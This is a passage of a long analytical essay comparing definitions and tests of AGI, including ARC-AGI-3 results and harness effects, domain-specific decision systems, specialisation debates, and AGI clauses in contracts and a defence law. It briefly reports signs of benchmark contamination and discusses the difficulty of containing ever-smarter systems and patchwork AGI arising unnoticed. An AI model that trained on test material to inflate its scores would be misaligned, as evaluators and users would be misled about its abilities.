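Both averages also leave out workarounds. The firm could write everything down and have the system read the notes each morning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the 2026 model of that name can already do something similar in Codex, the company's coding tool, where it can keep notes and search its earlier work when it runs out of room. Hendrycks and colleagues call such arrangements "capability contortions" and argue that feeding a model ever longer records is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. That may be right, but it is a claim about how well notes work, which an employer can test on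 the job.

Of the two averages, the geometric mean is the better guide to whether an unaided system can do a whole job, and the arithmetic mean is better for separate tasks. A list of what the job requires, with the cost of supplying whatever the system lacks, would be better than either. Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer their score as a forecast of automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and they note that some important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI.

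### A profile instead of a total

Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. The framework does not give a total score.

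Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, ideally private ones that an outside party has checked. They then plot a profile showing the system's percentile within the human sample on each of the ten faculties.

They expect that a system below the median on even one faculty would struggle in at least some real-world settings, and that one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many. The forgetful accountant would fail the easier of these standards, however good its other results. That seems a better outcome than a score of 90%.

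Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the points in their psychometric score, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Burnell and colleagues also differ in wanting to test the complete system, including its built-in tools, because users never interact with the model alone. They concede that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

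The paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and Burnell and colleagues don't think existing benchmarks are enough to measure AI's cognitive abilities reliably. Even with a complete profile of a system, they say, a hospital would still have to test it on the hospital's own work before deciding whether to install it.

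### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's objection applies to any test of what a system can already do. In Krakauer's summary, Chollet argues that benchmarks measure skill, and that a developer can give a system skill through enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. For example, a vocabulary test may not distinguish someone who learned Finnish in a year from someone who took forty. Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

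The ARC Prize Foundation's first two tests used puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Developers could train on huge numbers of similar puzzles, and the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports signs that they did, by accident or on purpose. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's mapping of numbers to colours, although nobody had given it the mapping.

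The third test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games have no instructions, words or numbers, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and the designers made these to differ from the public ones.

The score for each level compares the number of actions the AI takes (a) with the median for people who completed that level (h):

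S = (h ÷ a)².

If people typically need 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Credit for beating people is limited. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An AI that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 40%.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished it, so a typical person might well fail some of the games. AI systems are also compared only with people who succeeded. On the other hand, the score counts only actions, so an AI can reason between moves for any length of time, and at any cost, without lowering its score.

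When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and "very poorly defined". The AGI Society, which publishes research on general intelligence, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or a test.

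Brockman pointed to ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best result was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". A harness is the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote for itself. The adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With the adapter and no extra reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7%, far above its best result without the adapter. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect, which OpenAI had seen in July.

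Which score to use depends on the comparison. The standard harness treats every company's model alike. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still much higher than Sol's score.

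The 99.9% score seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Burnell and colleagues would also test the whole system. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, but now says Astra has surpassed human parity by this measure. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers received about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

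Harnesses built around particular games deserve more suspicion. Before launch, researchers hired by the foundation built some around a few games they could see. One raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence in such a result belongs to the people who wrote the harness. OpenAI says its own settings don't specifically target the test.

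ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It had warned at launch that a top score would not be proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, made a similar point to Information Age, and said he was confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

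Astra's results on longer professional work were also much lower. OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that gives partial credit, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, more than double Sol's 18.1%. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra improved on long knowledge tasks but did worse than Sol on a benchmark weighted by economic value. Office workers might not score 100% on these tests either, and OpenAI gives no human scores for comparison, so it is unclear from these figures whether Astra outperforms people at this work.

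Other companies have since caught up on the games. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 also used a provider adapter. Smaller models remain far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 89% on the first ARC test but only 2.82% on the third.

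The table applies each definition to Astra and, where there is evidence, to later models.

| Definition | Evidence | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997: usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations | strong computer work; no test of running a mine or a battle | not shown |
| Pennachin and Goertzel's book: self-understanding, self-control, varied problems, learning new ones | learns unfamiliar games and solves many kinds of problem; little evidence on self-understanding | arguably met |
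| Nilsson's employment test: ordinary human jobs | the jobs include roofing and dishwashing | not met |
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on AutomationBench, without a human baseline; the best system in the latest Remote Labor Index report completed 15.8% of freelance projects | not shown |
| OpenAI's other wording: "generally smarter than humans" | no stated measure or comparison group | untestable as worded |
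| Levels of AGI: Competent | many expert-level results, but no agreed list of tasks | plausible, undecided |
| METR: nearly all non-physical work, as well as an expert | Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 30 configurations, passed under a quarter of attempts at two-day office tasks | not met |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult's abilities | 57% for GPT-5; no official score since | unknown |
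| Burnell and colleagues: profile of ten faculties | no profile of a real system in the paper | unknown |
| ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently | 62.7% or 99.9% for Astra; up to 100% since | test passed; "any skill" not shown |

The Charter's use of the plural "systems" complicates its row. Days after the launch, OpenAI announced a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form a computer could check. The AGI Society rightly objects to crediting Astra with another model's discovery, but under the Charter's wording the two models could count together.

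### Whether more evidence would settle the question

Aguilera Briones thinks that better evidence alone will not end the argument, because the DeepMind levels, the psychometric score and Chollet's learning efficiency are three different quantities. When Microsoft researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, the two sides largely agreed about what the model could do but disagreed about whether that counted as AGI.

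Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. Such terms, often from politics or art, both describe and evaluate a thing, so competent speakers can agree on the facts and still disagree. Calling something intelligent likewise describes it and partly praises it. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, makes a related criticism of the Charter, asking why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence when it leaves out care, responsibility and democratic reasoning.

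This seems right for systems that meet some definitions but not others, such as Astra. But evidence can still narrow the dispute. Between March and September 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 99.9%, which removed most of the basis for arguing that AGI had not arrived because AI systems learned too slowly. If a system passed every test in the table, there would be very little left to dispute.

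Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue in Nature that AI has clearly reached human-level general intelligence. Their article came out seven months before Astra and a month before the best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Their conclusion looks premature if general intelligence means learning new skills as efficiently as people do, but much stronger if it means broad competence.

The best argument against such strict standards for AGI is that people don't hold one another to them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents mastery of everything they test, which a college degree doesn't guarantee, so many graduates would presumably fall short. A person with severe amnesia also still has general intelligence in the ordinary sense.

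That is a good reason not to demand perfection before using the term "AGI". It is much less useful for forecasts about work, because a person with severe amnesia can't do most jobs, however intelligent they are. Someone who accepts that AGI is here still has to find out which jobs it can do.

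## Systems that exceed people in one domain

Many forecasts about institutions could come true with systems far less general than AGI. For software to take over lending at a bank, it has to be good at lending, and the bank has to act on its output. It does not need to be competent in unrelated fields such as biology.

A domain-specific superhuman decision system, or domain system, is an AI system that passes three tests:

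- Its domain is bounded, so that people can usually tell in advance whether a case belongs there.
- It matches or beats a stated human baseline across that domain, and not only on a benchmark.
- Its output settles or steers a decision, meaning that someone would act differently if the output were different.

The word "superhuman" in the full name is slightly stronger than the second test, which a system can pass by matching its baseline.

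That test is also the easiest to overlook. A benchmark for lending might consist of a few thousand complete applications with known outcomes. But banks also receive applications from people who have just moved country, changed their name or inherited a farm, and these are part of lending even if the benchmark includes none like them.

### Four stages of a decision

A lender's program could be involved in any of four stages:

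- Prediction: it estimates that an applicant has a 4% chance of defaulting.
- Recommendation: it advises the lender to approve the loan.
- Decision: it approves the loan, which commits the lender.
- Execution: it transfers the money.

The program's recommendation should depend on how much the lender stands to gain or lose, as well as on the prediction. Suppose the lender earns $300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $6,000 on one that the borrower doesn't. The lender breaks even when the probability of default, p, satisfies 300 × (1 − p) = 6,000 × p, which makes p about 4.8%. The program should recommend approving an applicant whose predicted probability of default is below that. If a default would cost $8,000, the break-even point falls to about 3.6%, and the program should recommend rejecting the same applicant if the predicted probability is between 3.6% and 4.8%.

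A bank can find these costs in its accounts, but a court deciding bail can't. Even with a perfect forecast of who will appear, someone has to judge how many missed hearings must be prevented to justify jailing one person who would have turned up.

A system needs authority to make decisions rather than recommend them, and being accurate doesn't give it that authority. But the difference between recommending and deciding can be small in practice. If loan officers accept 998 of every 1,000 recommendations without opening the file, the program is effectively making the decisions. How often people overrule a system, and whether they are right to, is better evidence of who decides than their job titles.

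The industry calls systems that carry out decisions "agents", but *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no standard definition of the word. OpenAI's definition emphasises accomplishing tasks on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasises a model's control over its own process and tools. Execution can be separate from judgement, as when payment software transfers money without deciding who should get it. The main effect of giving both stages to one system is to remove the delay in which somebody might have caught a mistake.

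### Hard cases

| System | Bounded domain? | Matches or beats a human baseline? | Settles or steers a decision? | Domain system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | yes | yes, the best player alive | yes, the next move | yes |
| AlphaFold | yes | yes, though people don't do this unaided | only where someone acts on it | depends on the user |
| A lender's credit scorer | yes | often unknown | yes | not shown |
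| A general model that diagnoses patients | roughly | on one benchmark, against a weak baseline | not in the experiment | not shown |

Stockfish easily exceeds people at chess, but chess is a misleading model for other domains. The rules of chess define winning, so an engine needs nothing more to recommend a move once it has evaluated the positions it can reach. The lender's program also needed information about costs before it could recommend a decision, and a bail program would need a standard of justice.

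AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. It counts as superhuman on the DeepMind levels, but it makes no decisions by itself. If a drug company uses its predictions to choose which molecules to try, AlphaFold steers decisions there and passes the third test. In an organization that uses it only as a reference work, it is not a domain system.

A credit scorer that approves and rejects applicants makes decisions, but it may be no better at them than an experienced loan officer. The comparison is hard to check because the lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A lender might still prefer the scorer because it is cheap, quick and consistent. Institutions can therefore hand decisions to systems that have never been shown to outperform people, and loan officers' jobs may be at risk before software surpasses them.

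In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested a general model confined to one job, medical diagnosis. They turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises. A doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests at realistic prices, and commits to a diagnosis. A second AI holds the case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it.

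Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors. One argues against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests. With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, the most accurate version correctly diagnosed 85.5% of cases. Twenty-one practising doctors, who saw only the 56 most recent cases, averaged 19.9%, and the best of them got 41%.

On this benchmark, the system is superhuman compared with those 21 doctors. But they were all generalists who had agreed not to use search engines or language models. In ordinary practice, they could look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist.

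The benchmark also contains no healthy patients, so it can't measure false alarms. Suppose 10 of a clinic's 1,000 patients are seriously ill, and a system finds 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. About 50 people would then go through tests for serious illnesses they don't have. The experiment doesn't show whether the actual false alarm rate is 5% or 50%. Nori and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't claim to have shown that the system would help in a real clinic.

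### Built for one domain, or used in one

"Domain-specific" can describe how developers build a system or how people use it. DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict protein structures, and it can't draft a letter. The o3 model is general, but Microsoft restricted it to diagnosis in MAI-DxO.

The three tests are about how a system is used. A hospital that adopts either kind of system will want to know how often it is wrong, on which patients, and who will notice the errors. If two systems make the same mistakes on the same patients at the same price, it matters little to those patients whether one of them can also do unrelated tasks.

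A narrow job may require broad knowledge. One patient in the diagnosis experiment was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered tests including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The five-doctor version considered what poisons a patient might find in a hospital, asked about sanitizer, and got the diagnosis right for $795. The case called for knowledge of what someone desperate for alcohol might drink, which is as much about people as about medicine. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes a similar point about translation, a bounded task that may benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering.

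How a system is built still matters in at least two ways. First, a general model is less predictable than a specialized one, both in what it can do and in what it will do. Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that a top chess program will predictably only play chess, even though nobody can predict its moves. Second, an institution can easily give a general model new work. A hospital that uses one for diagnosis this year could have it handle billing and staff rotas next year with new instructions and a few more permissions. A hospital with a purpose-built scan reader would have to buy another system for those tasks.

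An institution can ignore how a system is built if it only cares whether its cases are decided well, but not if it also wants to know what else might go wrong or how far the system's role might spread.

### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think that AI research should stop aiming for generality. Their co-authors are Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. The argument goes roughly like this:

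1. Human intelligence is specialised, so it isn't a model of generality.
2. People are extremely useful anyway, so AI doesn't have to be general to be useful.
3. Resources are finite, so a specialist will beat a generalist at the specialist's own task.
4. Researchers should therefore aim for systems that can quickly learn to surpass people at particular important tasks.

The evidence for the first premise is mostly about evolution. People find walking easy and chess hard because their ancestors' survival depended on walking and not on chess, whereas chess has been easier than walking for computers. Goldfeder and colleagues question whether Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess. He is good compared with other people, but it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. People also lack some abilities without noticing, such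 as echolocation.

LeCun had made the claim publicly in December 2025, and The Decoder reported it under the headline *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis and Musk argue that the brain is general in a more modest sense, since it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data.

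Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if brains could in principle compute anything, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

That is true, but it matters less for institutions than it might seem. The vast majority of possible problems, such as finding a pattern in a particular string of random digits, are ones nobody would ever want solved. People designed courts, banks and hospitals around work that people can do. A system with exactly the human range of abilities would be specialized relative to all possible problems, but it could fill any existing job. Hassabis's sense of "general" is therefore more useful for forecasting how work will change. LeCun's becomes important if AI starts doing valuable things that people can't do at all.

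The second premise is hard to dispute, given what Stockfish and AlphaFold can do. The third is where the argument is weakest.

Goldfeder and colleagues support their view partly with the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies, roughly, that no learning method beats all the others on every possible problem. But most possible problems aren't worth solving, and those that are have a lot in common. Almost every office job, for example, involves reading, arithmetic and guessing what somebody wants. We can't tell from the theorem whether a system that learns one of these jobs will be better or worse at the next.

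Evidence suggests that training a model on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete for the model's capacity. Researchers call the harmful effect negative transfer.

Suppose there are ten tasks, each with a training budget of 100. Developers could build ten specialists with 100 each, or pool the money and build one general model with 1,000. In the general model, each task benefits from the 100 spent on it and from a fraction t of the 900 spent on the others.

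| Transfer between tasks (t) | Effective training per task, general model | Specialist with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 55 | specialist wins |
| 0 | 100 | tie |
| 0.5 | 550 | general model wins |

A specialist given the full 1,000 would still outperform the general model for any t below 1. The third premise applies to this case, where both systems have the same resources. But few tasks can attract as much investment as a product that sells to every industry, so the general model can outperform the specialist in practice even if the third premise is correct.

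Drexler's 2019 report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, objects that the report left out foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses.

Medicine is a good example of the change. As Nori and colleagues recount, researchers built expert-level diagnostic programs for kidney disease, pathology and trauma decades ago. These programs didn't spread, partly because each needed detailed data from experts on how findings relate to diseases. o3, a model not built specifically for diagnosis, got 78.6% of the journal's cases right with a minimal prompt. The five-doctor arrangement added at most 7 percentage points. Its effect on cost was much larger, and one version matched o3's accuracy while cutting the average bill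 from $7,850 to about $2,400. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the arrangement. So with the best model available, most of the skill came from the general system, and specialisation mainly reduced the cost.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that general models specialise internally. Many send each query to a subset of their parameters suited to it. The researchers say a system that handles both protein folding and laundry will do worse on proteins than a specialist unless it specialises in some such way. This protects the third premise but makes it much less relevant to a buyer. If a general model can contain its own specialists, a hospital has no reason to look for a specialised product, except perhaps to save money.

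AlphaFold is still a good example for advocates of specialised systems, since DeepMind got its results by designing and training a system for a single scientific problem. Specialisation probably helps most with tasks like this, where the data are very unlike ordinary text and a breakthrough is worth a dedicated effort.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a goal instead of AGI. An SAI can learn to surpass people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. They measure it by how quickly it learns a new skill rather than how many skills it already has. They regard this as close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, but they reject the label "general" and the use of human performance as the benchmark.

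Goldfeder and colleagues think that a goal for the field should be feasible, consistent and measurable, and they reject most definitions of AGI for failing one of these conditions. They argue that the definition in OpenAI's Charter is not measurable because testers would have to keep up with an ever-growing set of tasks. SAI has much the same problem, because a system's learning speed, like a score for generality, depends on which tasks the testers choose. A system might learn chess variants in a minute but never learn tax law. The definition of SAI limits the choice to tasks with "utility", but Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave that word undefined.

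SAI also isn't very specialised. A single system that could learn to beat people at everything they do would meet most definitions of AGI after a little practice. Although SAI is proposed as part of an argument for specialists, it describes a system that can become any specialist. That is a reasonable goal, but it is very different from a world of separate narrow tools.

Speed of adaptation matters to institutions because it affects how much warning they get. If engineers need five years to build a domain-specific system for a new profession, its members have time to prepare and regulators have time to write rules. With a general learner that needs only a weekend, both groups may first learn of the system when the product launches.

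### Superintelligence in chosen domains

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) announced a Microsoft team to build systems far beyond human ability that "tend towards the domain specific" and have real restrictions on their autonomy. He favors a series of focused systems because he expects them to be easier to control. He says nobody he has met can explain convincingly how to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers. In a news report carried by LexisNexis, he said that specialist systems could be superhuman while posing "virtually no existential risk whatsoever".

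"Medical superintelligence" refers to a domain system with a very high standard of performance, not to superintelligence in the usual sense. Suleyman told the same reporters that Microsoft had a "line of sight" to it within two to three years, and offered the diagnosis experiment as a sign of progress. The doctors averaged about 20%, and the best scored twice that, but his essay describes the average as the ceiling for human doctors.

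Medicine is the most clearly bounded of the three areas in the essay. The second is clean energy, which covers batteries, power grids, carbon removal and fusion. The third is a personal companion that would help everyone learn, act, be productive and feel supported, and it is hard to think of anything outside that domain.

The safety argument also depends on how Microsoft builds these systems. It is strong for something like AlphaFold, which has no abilities outside its domain to misuse. It is much weaker for MAI-DxO, which runs on a general model and inherits that model's abilities. Only instructions and permissions confine such a system to its domain, and someone can change those. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Microsoft was also developing its own frontier models. "Frontier" usually refers to the most capable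 general models, so Microsoft's specialist systems may well run on general models.

Suleyman admits that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster, which creates a collective action problem. A company that limits its AI to a few domains could lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Whether many domain systems add up to AGI

Drexler argued in 2019 that AI services could add up to general intelligence without any single system being an all-purpose agent. He called the result Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. An agent with open-ended goals and no time limit would not meet this definition.

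Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers part of it. Broad services are large tiles, narrow ones are small, and the gaps are services nobody has built yet. Some services match incoming tasks to the right tile. Others develop new services, so the collection can fill its own gaps. Drexler concludes that a sufficiently broad and extensible collection is general AI, and drops the traditional assumption that general intelligence must belong to a single agent.

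Drexler's best evidence that general intelligence can come from a system of specialised services is that organisations already work this way. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, engineering, finance and customer relations. No employee is an expert in all four, but together they can do things that none of them could do alone. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, written after the arrival of large language models, Drexler still described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. That seems compatible with foundation models, since one model could provide many of the services if given different instructions.

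In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform, and they argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents. In their example, one agent takes on a financial analysis and divides up the work. A second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse trends. The first then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

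Tomašev and colleagues expect economic incentives to favor groups of specialist systems, because the best general model costs too much for most tasks and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. A group might become general gradually, as it gains skills, or suddenly, when someone introduces better software for assigning the work. Either way, there might be no obvious moment when it becomes general. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks in many domains that no member can solve alone.

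Whether a collection of domain-specific systems counts as AGI depends on the definition. OpenAI's Charter refers to "systems", so a collection could qualify. Aguirre's definition is harder to meet. It requires a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of top human experts, as well as the ability to learn new skills and transfer abilities to new domains. Stockfish plays chess extremely well but has no generality. A general model that waits for instructions may have generality and intelligence, but it lacks autonomy.

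Aguirre says that no single person meets this standard, which he compares to the combined abilities of a large group of top experts. A collection of excellent domain systems could therefore come close, and would probably lack only autonomy. Aguirre recommends combining controllable AI tools into larger systems under human oversight, as an alternative to AGI. Tomašev and colleagues worry that similar combinations, which differ largely in who controls them, could become AGI without anyone noticing.

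A patchwork of agents can include people. If the agents set the objectives and hire people only for narrow expert tasks or physical work, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the group AGI in a weaker sense. If people set the objectives and the agents do everything else, the group depends on people for one of the abilities that made it general. A bank with excellent systems for lending, fraud detection and investment still needs someone to decide whether to lend to coal mines. Drexler expects people to keep making such decisions, because a system good enough to choose a strategy could equally well offer them several good ones.

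A collection may also fail to transfer what it learns. When a supervisor tells an accountant that a client's share prices are in cents, the accountant will probably watch for the same thing in the next client's tax return. In a collection of separate programs, the correction may improve only one of them. Developers can fix this more easily if the agents are copies of one model, by retraining the model and updating every copy, but then the collection is general largely because the model is.

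Some cases belong to no domain. In the office test with the misread South African share price, a group of specialized agents could easily have made the same mistake. One agent could copy the number correctly from the screen, a second could multiply it correctly by the number of shares, and a third could describe the total well, but the reported value of the holding would still be a hundred times too large. The error would lie in the handover between agents, which no agent was responsible for. Longer chains have more handovers. Aguirre calculates that a 20-step task comes out right only about half the time if each step is 97% reliable.

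When a collection of services lacks one that is needed, Drexler proposes that another service build it, though he expects this to be slower and more expensive than using an existing one. This works only if something in the collection detects that the case is new. LeCun prefers to describe intelligence as "what you do when you don't know", a phrase that The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* traces to a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget. A lending system with no prior examples of inherited farms may not detect that such an application is unfamiliar, and will score it anyway.

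## Definitions written into contracts and laws

A contract or law may give somebody new rights or duties when AGI arrives. Its definition of AGI is then a trigger definition, and disagreement about whether AGI has arrived can cost people money. Trigger definitions are common in ordinary law. For example, an employer with 50 staff may owe them things that an employer with 49 doesn't. It is much harder to tell whether AGI has arrived than to count employees, and the people best placed to tell often gain or lose by the answer.

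### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to cover its computing costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The licences would not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) followed this AGI clause through seven years of announcements.

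OpenAI's only public definition of AGI was in its Charter, which describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Willison points out that companies need a more concrete definition when they sign an agreement that depends on AGI. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on one in 2023. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate enough profit to pay Microsoft and the other early investors the maximum they could be owed, about $100 billion in total.

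Profit is a very strange way to define intelligence. If two companies build equally capable systems and compete until neither makes much profit, neither has AGI under this definition. If one then goes bankrupt and the other raises its prices, the survivor may have AGI, even though its software hasn't changed. A program that only designed profitable drugs could also qualify.

The profit test makes more sense as a contract term, because Microsoft would lose its rights to new technology only once OpenAI was able to pay its early investors in full. It also seems more objective than the Charter's definition, since accountants can add up profits. But the reported wording refers to an ability to generate profits, so someone would still have had to forecast how much the systems could make.

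In October, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The agreement also reduced how much depended on such a declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and would include models developed after AGI. Microsoft could now also pursue AGI itself, with limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration.

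A panel helps with the conflict of interest that either company would have in deciding whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI shared its revenue with Microsoft, and those payments would stop if the panel verified AGI. If OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and owed 20% of it (both invented figures), verification would end payments of $10 billion a year. But the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, and the announcement did not include the panel's definition of AGI. On 27 February 2026, the companies stated that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but they still did not publish the definition.

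Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment under which its payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but subject to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concluded from the wording that the AGI clause no longer applied, and so did The Verge.

| | October 2025 terms, if the panel verified AGI | April 2026 terms |
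|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | continues through 2032 | continues through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | ends | already ended |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | end at once, instead of after 2030 | not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | end | continue through 2030, up to the cap |

Just over four months after the amendment, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made his remark about "the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. By then, the remark had no obvious effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft. It wouldn't have been enough to end the payments under the October 2025 terms either, because a comment to reporters isn't a formal declaration. If OpenAI had then made a formal declaration and the panel had agreed, the payments would have stopped, and Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity and its rights to research methods.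 Under the older terms, Microsoft could have lost its rights to Astra itself if Astra passed the profit test.

The panel's decision would have been hard to predict. Astra arguably meets some published definitions of AGI but not others, so the result would have depended on wording that outsiders had never seen. The two companies may have had many reasons for changing the deal, but one advantage of the new terms is that they rely on a date, the end of 2030, that no one will dispute.

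### AGI in the defence act

Section 1535 of the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress enacted in December 2025, ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the second-highest officer in the armed forces chair the committee. It must plan for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", and assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI. The Deputy Secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part of the report.

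The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the act defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Kraus doesn't explain why the definition was removed. The word "potential" would have made it hard to apply, since optimists and sceptics disagree about the potential of nearly every large model.

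The missing definition of AGI matters less in section 1535 than it would in a contract, because no right or crime under the section depends on whether AGI has arrived. The committee has to study AGI, and it can choose one definition or use several. The main danger is that readers of its report will compare American and Chinese progress toward AGI without noticing that the two assessments use different standards.

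### A ban on artificial superintelligence

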